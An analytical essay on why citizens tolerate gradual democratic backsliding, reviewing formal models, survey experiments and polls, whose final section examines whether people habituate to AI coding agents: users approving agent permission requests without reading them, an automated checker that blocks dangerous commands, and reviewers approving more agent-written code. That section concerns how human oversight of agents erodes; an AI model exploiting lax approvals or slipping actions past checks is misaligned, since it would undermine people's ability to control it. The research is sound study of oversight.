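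Nalepa (2020), in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding*, argues that Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) kept support while eroding democracy in small steps. After winning the 2015 election, PiS replaced liberal judges on the Constitutional Tribunal with its own sympathisers and described this as removing the remnants of communism. The explanation was plausible because Poland had barely vetted its judges for communist collaboration, and the Tribunal had struck down laws that would have required such vetting. A sincere anti-communist could therefore have wanted the same reforms as an autocrat. In Nalepa's survey data, people could be strongly committed to the rule of law and still approve of PiS, particularly if they saw the court reforms as overdue decommunisation.

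The survey can't show that this belief caused the support. People who already liked PiS may have adopted its explanation afterwards. Experiments are better evidence. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg ran one in Poland and report clear support for the model. *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability* (Chiopris and Nalepa, 2024) describes another, run around the 2019 Polish elections. In that experiment, when people were unsure of a leader's intentions, those with less experience of living under democracy were more likely to re-elect a leader who made sweeping changes. These people may have had less of a democratic past to compare the changes with, which would be a baseline effect, or they may just have found the leader's intentions harder to read.

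### Frightening people, then backing down

The opposite prediction comes from Grillo and Prato, in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*. In their model, a leader first decides whether to challenge democratic norms, for example by defying a court or suspending parliament. Citizens see the challenge and form an expectation of how bad things will get. The leader then either escalates fully or holds off, which still does some damage. Citizens judge the leader partly by the result and partly by whether it was better or worse than they had feared:

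*v* = *u* + *n* × (*u* − reference point)

Here *u* is the outcome's material payoff to the citizen. The reference point is the payoff the citizen expected after seeing the challenge, *n* is the weight on relief or disappointment, and *v* is total utility. A citizen supports the leader if *v* is at least 0.

Take a citizen with neutral policy views, who neither gains nor loses from the leader's policies and cares only about the damage to democracy. Full escalation costs this citizen 1 and holding off costs 0.3. After the challenge, the citizen thinks both are equally likely, so the reference point is the average, −0.65. If *n* is 2, the outcomes are:

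| What the leader does | Material payoff *u* | Reference point | Total utility *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never challenges | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenges, then holds off | −0.3 | −0.65 | +0.4 |
| Challenges, then escalates fully | −1 | −0.65 | −1.7 |

This citizen is 0.3 worse off under a leader who challenges and then holds off than under one who never challenges, but feels better about the leader who holds off (+0.4 against 0). Relief adds 2 × 0.35 = 0.7, which outweighs the 0.3 loss. A neutral citizen is undecided about a leader who never challenges, so in this model the retreat wins over the people whose support is most in doubt.

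The even odds are just an assumption of this example. In the full model, Grillo and Prato require equilibrium beliefs, which means that citizens' expectations have to match what leaders really do. Citizens therefore fear the worst only because some leaders do escalate fully. (The example also combines a strong weight on relief with a cheap retreat, which puts it outside the main case in the article. At *n* = 2, that case requires holding off to cost more than 0.5, but Grillo and Prato report that their main result is stronger when this condition fails.)

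This tactic stops working if citizens confidently expect the leader to retreat. With the numbers above, relief outweighs the damage only if citizens think full escalation is more than about 21% likely. A leader who used the tactic three times would do 0.9 of damage, nearly as much as one full escalation. But people who had watched two retreats might well expect a third, and if they were certain of it, they would feel no relief, only the loss of 0.3. This extends the example and is not one of Grillo and Prato's results, but it suggests that a leader can't erode democracy this way for long without sometimes carrying out the threat.

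Uncertainty about the leader matters for the same reason. Grillo and Prato find that the less citizens know about a leader's real aims, the more often leaders challenge norms and then retreat. If citizens are uncertain enough and their relief at a retreat matters enough, even some leaders who dislike backsliding will backslide to gain popularity. They suggest that this favours politicians with a personal following over those tied to a party with a well-known programme.

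In a polarized country, citizens have strong policy preferences, so their support depends less on how the leader treats democracy. Leaders then lose less by escalating fully, but they also gain less from citizens' relief when they stop short. Grillo and Prato therefore predict that polarization leads to fewer mild violations and more severe ones where relief matters a lot and uncertainty is high. Where relief matters little or uncertainty is low, they predict the more familiar result, that polarization makes backsliding more likely. A rough comparison of 16 Western countries over 2009–2019 fits the first prediction, though Grillo and Prato call it only a preliminary check.

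In this model, stronger courts and legislatures may also encourage leaders to challenge norms more often, although full escalation becomes less common. These institutions limit the damage from a challenge that ends in retreat, which makes the relief at the retreat greater.

Fear and relief differs from habituation and from the moving baseline described earlier. A moving baseline shifts after conditions have worsened, whereas here citizens look ahead and lower their reference point before the worst has happened. They must also still care about what they nearly lost, or they would feel no relief. Grillo and Prato also considered a model of desensitization, but found that it can't explain why leaders retreat, since a leader facing people who mind less and less would do better to keep going.

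### Did leaders gain support by retreating?

Grillo and Prato illustrate their theory with British polls. In August 2019, Prime Minister Boris Johnson had Parliament suspended for five weeks. The public opposed this by 46% to 30%, and Johnson's net approval (approval minus disapproval) fell from −7% in late July to −18% in mid-September. The Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful on 24 September, and Johnson promised to respect the ruling. By the end of October, his net approval had risen to +2%.

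That fits the theory, but the court forced the retreat, and Johnson also agreed a new Brexit deal with the European Union in October. Either the deal or relief could explain the recovery.

The Turkish example has a timing problem, because President Erdoğan's net approval fell before his party had the Istanbul mayoral election annulled, although the party had already begun to contest the result. The party narrowly lost the election in March 2019, had the result annulled in May, lost the repeat election in June and accepted the defeat. Erdoğan's net approval fell from −2.2% in March to −6.6% in April, then recovered to +1.3% by September. In Poland, support for PiS fell from about 40% to 35% while a near-total ban on abortion was moving through parliament in 2016. It recovered only to 38% after the party gave in to mass protests.

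These examples show that a leader can survive an unpopular challenge, but they are weak evidence that relief is the reason. Grillo and Prato chose them to illustrate the theory, and approval ratings often recover after a dip, whatever caused the dip. A better test would compare leaders who retreated with similar leaders who did not.

### Small steps against people who forget nothing

In other formal models, gradual erosion can succeed even if everyone sees each step clearly and expects the next. Grillo and colleagues describe one by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski, in which voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad leader with a better one. The leader can take steps that each raise their chance of staying in office against the voters' wishes. If the current opponent is an extremist, voters may knowingly accept such a step in return for better policies now. By the time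 a good opponent comes along, the leader may have tilted elections so far that voting for the opponent no longer helps.

William Howell and colleagues model a legislature or court that can block a leader's requests for more power. It usually disagrees with the leader, but it may grant some power in advance because it would want the leader to act in an emergency. Each concession reduces what the next refusal can achieve. For example, if the leader can already move policy from 0 to 0.2 and asks for the power to move it to 0.3, refusing no longer keeps policy at 0.

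The legislature refuses less and less because its options have become worse, not because it has lowered its standards. From outside, this looks like creeping normality, since each new request is only slightly larger than the last. But reminding the legislature of where things started would not restore its options.

### Six steps by a governor of one's own party

The mild-start and partial-retreat theories disagree about whether a leader should begin mildly or severely, and an experiment can test this. For *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) surveyed 4,234 American adults in January 2024. Participants read about a hypothetical governor of their own state who belonged to their party and agreed with them on education funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. For independents, Yeung chose the governor's party at random. This made it a hard test, because participants had good reason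 to keep supporting the governor despite what the governor did to democracy.

Participants then read about six actions, set three months apart in the story. After each one, they said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which lets voters dismiss an official before the end of the term. In three of the four conditions, the six actions were violations of democratic norms. An earlier survey of 1,568 people had rated how much each would harm democracy. From least to most harmful, the governor:

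1. barred election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities that help to run elections
2. supervised police investigations of politicians and their associates
3. banned rallies by extremists of the opposing party in the state capital
4. ruled by executive order when opposition legislators would not pass the governor's laws
5. signed an electoral map that gave the governor's party extra seats despite its decline in the polls
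6. proposed abolishing the bipartisan election commission

One group of about 1,050 people read about these undemocratic acts in order of rising severity, another in order of falling severity, and a third in a mixed order. A fourth group read about a governor whose actions were controversial but not undemocratic, such as vetoing a bill, delaying the budget and serving constituents badly.

| Condition | Chance of a first vote for recall in any period, compared with the controversial governor | Never voted for recall |
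|---|---|---|
| Rising severity | 37% higher | 18–19% |
| Falling severity | 81% higher | 18–19% |
| Mixed order | 43% higher | 18–19% |
| Controversial governor | – | 40% |

The percentages in the middle column are averages over the six periods, and they hide how the gap changed. After one action, 30% of people had voted for recall in the rising condition and 52% in the falling one. After two actions, the figures were 46% and about 68%. By the sixth action the gap had closed, and more than four in five people in each violation condition had voted for recall at least once. (Because the gap was not constant, the data do not strictly fit the statistical method behind the percentages, but the raw shares tell the same story.)

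A mild start delayed punishment but did not prevent it. Starting with the worst violation was clearly the riskiest strategy for the governor. Yeung had predicted that the rising order would work best, but it did not clearly beat the mixed order, since the small difference between them could easily be chance. This may be because both orders left the worst violation until late, sixth in the rising order and fifth in the mixed one. If so, a leader gains by postponing the worst step, and gains little more by making each step only slightly larger than the last.

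Yeung suggests that people may have been adding up the violations and voting for recall once the total was too high. This would explain why the groups converged, because all three read about the same six violations, so their totals differed early on but were equal by the end. It also fits the idea that people accumulate grievances when a single actor takes every step. If people in the rising condition had compared each violation only with the previous one, they should have had little reason to object after the first, but about half of them first voted for recall at a later step.

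Some of this accumulation was not a response to the violations. Among people who shared the controversial governor's party and policies, 60% voted for recall at least once, even though that governor had done nothing undemocratic. In real life, American voters have recalled only two governors. A vote for recall in a survey has no real consequences, and asking six times gives people six chances to say yes. If 14% of those who had not yet voted for recall did so each time, for whatever reason, 60% would have done so by the end. The difference from the controversial governor, 21 percentage points, is the better measure of how much people punished the violations themselves.

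The steps were also not very small. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the harm to democracy at 50 for the mildest violation and 68 for the worst. The rising condition therefore began with a violation that people considered nearly three-quarters as harmful as the worst one. A leader whose first step rated 5 might delay punishment for much longer, or avoid it.

The experiment also did not directly test fear and relief. Grillo and Prato's leader threatens something and then does less of it. Yeung's governor, in the falling condition, withdrew nothing and committed another, slightly milder violation every three months. Yeung also measured when each person first voted for recall, so someone who voted for recall after the first violation and later changed their mind would still count as an early recall. The result is evidence against the broader idea that a leader can shock voters first and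 then benefit from their lower standards, because 52% had already voted for removal after the first shock. But it does not show whether a real retreat would have won some of them back.

### Would the same thing happen outside a survey?

Participants had no history with the governor, and Yeung accepts that voters may become attached to a real politician and be slower to remove one. The descriptions were also neutral, whereas a real governor would offer reasons. In the model of Chiopris and colleagues, a closet autocrat survives mainly through a good cover story. PiS, for example, presented its weakening of the courts as getting rid of communist judges. Without such a story, participants probably found it easier to see the six actions as a pattern.

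Recall was also always available in the experiment, and nothing the governor did made it harder. Only nineteen American states have recall elections for state officials, although Yeung found similar effects in states with and without them. More importantly, a real leader can use the early steps to weaken whatever might stop the later ones. Whether people reacted at the first step or the fifth didn't affect the final result in the experiment, but it could decide the outcome in Luo and Przeworski's model, because elections may no longer be able to remove the leader by the fifth step. A delay of two or three steps could then let the leader escape punishment entirely.

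The experiment also compressed fifteen months of events into one short survey, so participants judged the sixth violation only minutes after reading about the first. A voter in a real state would have seen fifteen months of other news in between, and might need a journalist or an opposition politician to bring up the earlier violations. Yeung assumes that opponents would do so, which is reasonable where they can still reach the public.

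For these reasons, the design can't detect habituation that takes years. In the moving-baseline model with *a* = 0.2, fifteen months under worse conditions would move people's baseline about a quarter of the way towards those conditions. Reading about them for a few minutes would hardly move it. People would therefore give the same answers in this survey whether or not their baselines shift over the years. The result is evidence that people add up small steps when they can see them all together, but not that they still do so after several years.

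Participants may already have been somewhat habituated before the study. They rated the ban on outside money for election offices as the least harmful violation. Many Republican states had already passed such laws, and this familiarity may partly explain the rating. But it can't be the whole explanation, because parties have drawn electoral maps to their own advantage for much longer, and participants rated that as the second most harmful violation.

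A longer version of the experiment could test for habituation directly. Researchers could send the same six reports to one group over a year or two and show them to another group in a single sitting. If fewer people in the first group voted to recall the governor, researchers could ask that group to list what the governor had done. People who left out the early violations would have lost track of them. If people listed all six and still kept the governor, the researchers could have the governor abandon the policies those people liked, to see whether the policies were the reason.

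## What else explains why citizens tolerate backsliding?

Citizens can tolerate backsliding for years without getting used to it. Political scientists have proposed at least five other explanations, and each predicts something that habituation does not. If people habituate, they should object more to the first violation than to the tenth, whichever party commits it. The other explanations mostly predict that some citizens will tolerate even the first violation but change their minds if their party loses power or they learn something new.

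### Party loyalty and policy

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested whether Americans would give up a favoured candidate to protect democracy. Participants chose between two hypothetical candidates with different parties and policies. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party. Only about 3.5% of voters would abandon their preferred candidate over such a position.

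A real election in Montana gave similar results. On the evening before a special election in May 2017, the Republican candidate assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare votes from before and after it. People who voted after the assault punished him less in strongly partisan precincts than in moderate ones.

In this explanation, people see the violation and dislike it, but they dislike the other party's policies more. If so, they should object much more when both candidates offer the same policies. In *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), a Yale press release, Svolik says that if so few people punish undemocratic behaviour in one of the world's oldest democracies, "we shouldn't be surprised" that voters failed to stop autocrats in Turkey, Hungary or Venezuela. But as with Yeung's experiment, some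 participants may have been habituated before the study.

Opinion polls also show large differences by party. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are confident that the coming election will be fair and accurate:

| | Republicans | Democrats | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 75% | 46% | 59% |
| August 2022 | 46% | 81% | 64% |
| July 2024 | 47% | 77% | 61% |
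| July 2026 | 55% | 58% | 55% |

The overall figure moved by at most nine points, but the parties swung about 30 points in opposite directions between 2020 and 2022, after the presidency changed hands. If people were just getting used to worse elections, both parties should have moved the same way.

### Judging one's own side as democratic

People may also avoid the choice between democracy and policy by deciding that their side did nothing undemocratic. Krishnarajan (2023) argues in *Rationalizing Democracy* that this is common. DRG Links' *Trade-offs between democratic principles and instrumental gains* reports that in survey experiments across 22 democracies, people tended to see a politician's undemocratic behaviour as democratic if it promoted a policy they wanted, and democratic behaviour as undemocratic if they opposed the policy. PsyPost's *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic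 actions that help their party* reports that supporters of both parties in the United States make such excuses.

Partisans who sincerely see no violation when their own party breaks a norm are easy to mistake for habituated citizens. Unlike habituated citizens, they should see the violation immediately if the other party does the same thing.

Recent fights over electoral maps provide a rough test. American states normally redraw their congressional districts every ten years, but in 2025 and 2026 politicians in several states tried to redraw them early to gain seats. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report by political scientists who regularly survey experts and the public, asked people in July 2026 whether their state's districts were fair. Among Democrats, 33% said yes in states where Republicans had attempted an early redraw, compared with 80% in states where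 Democrats had. Among Republicans, 48% said yes in states where Democrats had attempted one, compared with 86% in states where Republicans had.

People can reasonably think a map unfair when opponents have redrawn it to beat them. But they also rated their districts as fairer where their own party had tried to redraw them than where nobody had (80% against 68% among Democrats, and 86% against 76% among Republicans). This may be partly because people in states run by their own party already trusted their districts more.

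### A different idea of democracy

Some citizens think democracy means rule by whoever wins the election. To them, a judge who strikes down a government's laws is obstructing the majority, so weakening the courts makes the country more democratic. *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* (Clayton, 2022) cites survey experiments by two other teams suggesting that people fail to punish some violations because the violations fit their own idea of how democracy should work. According to PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?*, researchers have turned to this explanation partly because studies of party loyalty have had mixed results.

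People who hold this view should approve of weaker courts from the start, and should still approve when the other party is in power. They should object as strongly as anyone to a rigged election.

For *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), Bright Line Watch asked people to rate a hypothetical country with fair elections, a free press and courts that regularly overrule the government. On a scale from 0 to 100, experts gave it 93, Democrats 79 and Republicans 68. Republicans gave the real United States 64, so they saw little difference between the two countries. This suggests that Republicans want something other than what the experts call a strong democracy, although some people may just avoid giving very high scores.

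### Failing to see where a measure leads

A government that wants to control the courts may first enlarge them or change how it appoints judges. Clayton calls such steps "groundwork" and distinguishes them from the power grabs they make possible. She ran two large survey experiments in the United States using real proposals for election reform. Participants considered the groundwork much less threatening than the power grab, and even less threatening when politicians presented it as good for democracy. Comfortable majorities in both parties supported groundwork by their own side.

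These people still have their original standard, so they should object strongly once the power grab comes. They should also object earlier if someone explains what the groundwork allows. Habituated people would already know what the government had done, so an explanation should make less difference to them.

However, people may be right to give groundwork a lower rating. If only one such measure in ten leads to a power grab, it should alarm them less than the grab itself. To show that citizens lack foresight, researchers would have to compare people's estimates of that risk with how often such measures have led to power grabs.

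### Expecting the other side to cheat first

People who value democracy may support breaking its rules if they think their opponents are about to do so. Alia Braley and colleagues tested this in 2023. In a survey of 1,973 Americans, the more willing people believed the other party's supporters were to subvert democratic norms, the more willing they were to do so themselves. In two experiments with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, the researchers told people that their opponents were more committed to democracy than the participants had thought. Participants became more committed themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who break democratic norms.

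*Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators’ Support for Undemocratic Practices* (2023) found in an experiment that state legislators, too, greatly overestimated how undemocratic the other party's voters were.

Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents should have made little difference if their tolerance came from habituation. But the experiments measured attitudes soon after the correction, and voters outside the laboratory will keep hearing that the other side cheats. In July 2026, only 25% of Republicans told Bright Line Watch that American elections were free of pervasive fraud or manipulation, down from 50% in February 2025.

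California may be an example of retaliation. After Texas Republicans redrew their state's map, California's Democrats passed their own map and voters approved it. Yet only 13% of Democrats nationally approved of early redistricting for party advantage in September 2025, and 11% in July 2026. Many Californians probably voted for something they considered wrong because Republicans had done it first.

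Other citizens object but stay quiet out of fear, or because they can't agree on what to do. Somer and McCoy (2026) find in *Alarm or Caution?* that defenders of democracy often split over how urgent the threat is and how to fight it. They also find that only four of the 25 countries that have backslid since 1990 have reversed the decline.

### Does support for democracy rise when democracy declines?

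If people get used to having less democracy, they might also come to want less of it. *In the Mood for Democracy* (Claassen, 2020) found the opposite. It combined 1,391 national surveys to estimate how strongly people in 135 countries supported democracy in each year, over periods of up to 30 years. In simplified form, its model is:

change in support = *b*₁ × (change in democracy) + *b*₂ × (last year's level of democracy) + other terms

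The coefficient *b*₁ is negative if people behave like a thermostat, demanding more democracy when they get less, and *b*₂ is positive if living in a democracy teaches people to value it. After correcting two data errors in 2023, Claassen estimated *b*₁ at −0.061 (standard error 0.024). In Venezuela, for example, support for democracy rose soon after Hugo Chávez won the 1998 election, and rose further as he dismantled democratic institutions.

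The effect is small. Both variables are measured in standard deviations, so democracy would have to fall by a full standard deviation, a very large decline, to raise support by 0.06 standard deviations that year.

The result also depends on how researchers code the surveys. Hu, Tai and Solt, in *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change*, tried four rules for deciding which answers count as support for democracy and four ways of treating people who did not answer. In 11 of the 16 combinations, an increase in democracy significantly raised support within three decades. They found no significant declines in support of the kind the thermostat theory predicts, and concluded that the question remains unsettled.

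If the pattern Hu and colleagues found also works in reverse, a long period with less democracy would gradually reduce support for democracy, which would look a lot like generational amnesia. But losing democracy may not have the opposite effect of gaining it.

Even if Claassen is right that support for democracy rises when democracy declines, people may still get used to the loss. Thermostatic support responds to changes in democracy, so the extra support fades once the decline stops, as objections do in the moving-baseline model. A thermostatic response would therefore be good evidence that people notice a loss, but not that they continue to mind it.

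### Are ratings steady because standards have fallen?

Bright Line Watch's experts gave American democracy an average rating of 67 out of 100 in November 2024 and 53 in April 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. By July 2026, their rating had risen to 60. The public's average rating was 49 in April 2025 and 52 in both early 2026 and July 2026.

A steady rating of 52 could mean that conditions stayed equally bad and people kept their standards, or that conditions got worse and people's standards fell with them. The recovery in the experts' rating is ambiguous too. In the moving-baseline model with *a* = 0.2, a 14-point drop feels like a 10.6-point drop after 15 months, so their rating would have risen to about 56 even if nothing had improved.

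The experts' standards probably did not change much, because their ratings improved only on principles that recent events had affected. Between September 2025 and early 2026, the ratings changed significantly on only two of 35 democratic principles. The share of experts who said that the courts effectively limit the president rose from 18% to 32% after the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs. The share who said that politicians do not use the military for political ends rose from 20% to 45% after the National Guard left several cities. If the experts had become more lenient, their ratings should have risen on many of the other principles too.

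The public's average rating held steady, but from early 2026 to July it fell from 64 to 59 among Republicans and rose from 45 to 50 among Democrats. Bright Line Watch found a similar pattern in confidence in the vote count, and suggests that one reason may be the growing likelihood that Democrats would win back Congress.

Some Republicans do seem to have lowered their standards. In early 2026, Bright Line Watch reported a significant fall in the share of Republicans who considered it important that the constitution and the courts limit the president. Habituation could explain this, but party loyalty explains it at least as well, because the president was a Republican and neither experts nor Democrats changed their views in the same way.

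On other questions, people became stricter as violations became more common, which is the opposite of what simple habituation predicts. Between September 2025 and July 2026, many states redrew their electoral maps early or debated doing so, while approval of the practice fell from 30% to 20% among the public and from 52% to 34% among Republicans. Far fewer Republicans than in 2019 thought it appropriate to use the Justice Department to investigate political opponents, although Trump's administration had prosecuted two prominent critics.

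Bright Line Watch also tested people's memories, by asking them in July 2026 to rate American democracy in earlier years. Democrats' answers differed from what other Democrats had said at the time:

| Year | Democrats' rating at the time | Democrats' rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 56 | 63 |
| 2019 | 54 | 59 |
| 2020 | 52 | 60 |
| 2024 | 62 | 52 |

Personal amnesia, which would make the past seem more like the present, fits only the last row. Democrats now rate 2024 about the same as today, although the ratings they gave at the time show a large fall since then. For the other years, they remember democracy as better than they rated it at the time, so the decline since Trump's first term looks larger to them.

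A lower standard could also explain the higher ratings for 2017 to 2020, since people who have seen worse may rate those years more generously. But it can't explain why Democrats now rate 2024 ten points lower than they did at the time. Bright Line Watch links that drop to Trump's victory at the end of the year. Republicans' ratings fit this explanation, because they now rate 2024, when Trump won, higher than they did at the time, and 2020, when he lost, lower.

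Most Americans still seem to have an earlier, better standard in mind. In a survey published in April, Pew Research Center (2026) found that most think American democracy used to be a good example for other countries but has not been in recent years. About seven in ten were dissatisfied with how democracy was working.

### People who grew up under backsliding

The American surveys cover too short a period to test for generational amnesia. Hungary is a better test, because Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party took power in 2010, when a Hungarian aged 30 in 2026 was only 14. If young people accept whatever they grew up with, they should be the most content with Fidesz. But polls before the 2026 election generally found the party weakest among the young.

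That counts against a strong form of generational amnesia, but young Hungarians may have opposed Fidesz over jobs or corruption and still have considered a compliant press normal. They could also compare Hungary with other European countries, which gave them a standard that did not depend on remembering 2009. A better test would be to ask Hungarians of different ages to rate the same written description of a country's courts and media.

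People can also want a kind of government they have never had. Claassen found high support for democracy in some countries with little or no experience of it, such as Azerbaijan and Zimbabwe, but low support in others, including China and Vietnam.

### False security

People may also tolerate violations because they have seen so few of them. In *When democratic experience distorts democracy*, Frederiksen found in data from 43 countries that citizens of young democracies punish governments for undemocratic behaviour, while citizens of old ones do not. He suggests that citizens of old democracies trust the authorities, assume someone else will deal with any threat, and believe backsliding would not happen in their country. A 2025 article in *Communications Psychology* similarly argues that a stable democratic past creates a false sense of security.

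False security is close to habituation, but people have become used to safety rather than to violations. Tolerance should be highest where violations have been frequent if habituation is the cause, and where they have been rare if false security is. A serious scare should also make people more alert if they were falsely secure. Frederiksen's result favours false security, but old and young democracies differ in many other ways, including how firmly voters are attached to parties. In the Polish experiment by Chiopris and Nalepa, by contrast, people with less experience of democracy were more forgiving when they were unsure of a leader's intentions.

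A long stable past is evidence that a democracy is safe. By the rule of three, 80 years without a breakdown rule out an annual risk above roughly 4%. But a risk just below that would still mean nearly a one-in-three chance of a breakdown within a decade. The past record is also less informative if today's leaders behave differently from earlier ones.

### Democratic near misses

*Dodging the autocratic bullet* (Abels, Huttunen and colleagues, 2024) applies to democracies Rasmussen's account of how organisations drift into danger. In a democracy, the backup systems are courts, parliaments, the media and informal norms. They usually prevent visible harm when a leader breaks a norm, so they can wear down unnoticed, and democracy can then collapse quickly.

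Rasmussen's drift can happen without anyone's standards changing. But Abels and colleagues also think that leaders who break norms signal to the public that such behaviour is acceptable. If so, people may lower their standards because they follow their leaders, which again predicts a split by party.

Their evidence comes from near misses, in which a democracy deteriorated but at least partly recovered within a few years. They list Finland and Britain in the 1930s, Spain in 1981, Colombia in 2010, Sri Lanka in 2015 and South Korea in 2017.

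Several of these cases were not gradual. In Finland, the nationalist Lapua Movement kidnapped communist politicians, and its supporters threatened violence in 1932 unless they got a new government. In Spain, 200 civil guards interrupted the election of a prime minister. British support for Oswald Mosley's fascists fell after violence at a rally in 1934. These cases suggest that an open threat can provoke resistance, but they provide little evidence about what happens without one. Abels and colleagues also selected countries that recovered, and discussed only one collapse, Chile in 1973, for contrast.

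After a near miss, people may conclude that the system works rather than that it nearly failed. *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026) reported that political scientists saw the November elections as a success for democracy. But by the summer, 11 of the 37 kinds of democratic erosion that Bright Line Watch was tracking for 2025–2026 had already occurred, including a court holding part of the executive branch in contempt. Taking the midterms as proof that these events did not matter would repeat NASA's mistake with the O-rings.

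### How much is left for habituation?

Habituation probably explains only a small part of citizens' tolerance in the first few years of backsliding. Reactions differ by party from the start and can reverse when power changes hands. Americans also became less tolerant of early redistricting as they saw more of it. As a rough guess, if everyone reacted to each new violation as strongly as to the first, about one in ten of those who now tolerate backsliding would object. Nobody has measured this, and the figure could be close to zero or as high as one in four.

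Habituation could matter more over a decade or longer, when people's baselines have had time to shift and many voters never knew the earlier conditions. It may also affect attention more than opinion. A pollster who asks about a violation reminds people that it happened, so surveys may miss citizens who have stopped following the news but would object if asked.

Researchers would have the best chance of separating habituation from party loyalty when a new party takes power and keeps using its predecessor's methods. Loyal supporters of the old government should suddenly start to object, while people who had got used to the methods should still tolerate them. People who believe that election winners should face few limits would also tolerate them, but would have approved from the beginning. To tell these groups apart, researchers would need to have surveyed the same people every year since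 before the backsliding began.

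## Are people getting used to handing decisions to AI systems?

Software can log every decision people hand over to it, so researchers can watch habits change instead of asking people about them afterwards. The logs generally show that people approve more of an AI system's actions as they gain experience with it. The reason is harder to establish because the systems were also improving during that time, and it may be sensible to check a better tool less often.

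### Letting an agent act without asking

Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software. When Anthropic first studied its use, the agent asked for the user's approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it take every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

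But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's instruction until the agent stops.) Anthropic thinks users are changing how they oversee the agent rather than giving up oversight. Users who let the agent run without approving every action have more need to interrupt, because they have to step in when it goes wrong.

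That is plausible, but interrupting an agent is a poor substitute for approving its actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These users were mostly steering the work rather than watching for dangerous actions. An interruption may also come too late, whereas refusing approval stops an action before it happens.

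The study also compares users with different amounts of experience, so it doesn't necessarily show that anyone changed. The users in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results five months later. Reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five a day, and people who use the agent that often may have trusted it more from the start.

Some of the trust was probably deserved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff who help an agent less because it needs less help have not lowered their standards. (Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so the doubling is a rough estimate.)

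### Approving without reading

By August 2026, Anthropic was less optimistic about approvals. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most requests are for routine commands, so even careful users might approve nearly all of them.

To find out how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

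The decline looks like habituation, but it explains little of the overall failure. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so staying that alert throughout would have lowered the overall share only from 86% to 83%. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, and all of them were in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and people who saw it late. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

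Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans run in "auto mode", in which an automated checker decides which actions can go ahead. The checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Even if that figure is somewhat too high, developers have a good reason to let the checker decide.

Many users will let the checker decide without having chosen to, because it is now the default. The share of sessions without human approval will therefore be a much weaker measure of people's trust than it was in early 2026.

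Being careful about one kind of check does not seem to make people careful about another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

People object when they can see that something is wrong. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses real coding sessions and reports that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts even when the agent wrote all the code. Yet those sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote the code themselves. A program with a security flaw usually appears to work, so users who judge an agent by whether the program runs can object often and still miss the flaw.

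### The same reviewers over seven months

On GitHub, where programmers share and develop code, human reviewers often check a proposed change before it becomes part of a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents during seven months of 2025, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

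Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. In the rest, reviewers only left comments. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews.

Several findings suggest that the reviewers had changed. Their experience predicted approval better than the date did. If the agents had simply improved, the date should have mattered more. The changes did not get shorter. Reviewers were also not becoming more lenient in general, since approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell from about 38% in January to 29% in June.

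Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more code but still inspect it as closely as before. However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code. They comment mostly on problems, so better code would get fewer comments as well as more approvals.

The other evidence has similar gaps. Each reviewer's experience grew as the months passed, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from that of the date. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions. Approval of human-written changes may have fallen because teams gave the easy jobs to agents and kept the hard ones.

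The study did not measure code quality, so it is unclear whether reviewers became careless or were right to trust the agents more. More bugs from the changes they approved later in the year would indicate carelessness, while fewer would justify the added trust.

### Drivers who stop watching the road

Automation complacency is the tendency of people to check an automated system less after it has mostly worked well. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers in a simple flight simulator had to spot failures in an automated system while doing two other tasks. They missed many more failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied. They did not have this problem when watching the system was their only task, which suggests that people direct their attention where they think it will be most useful.

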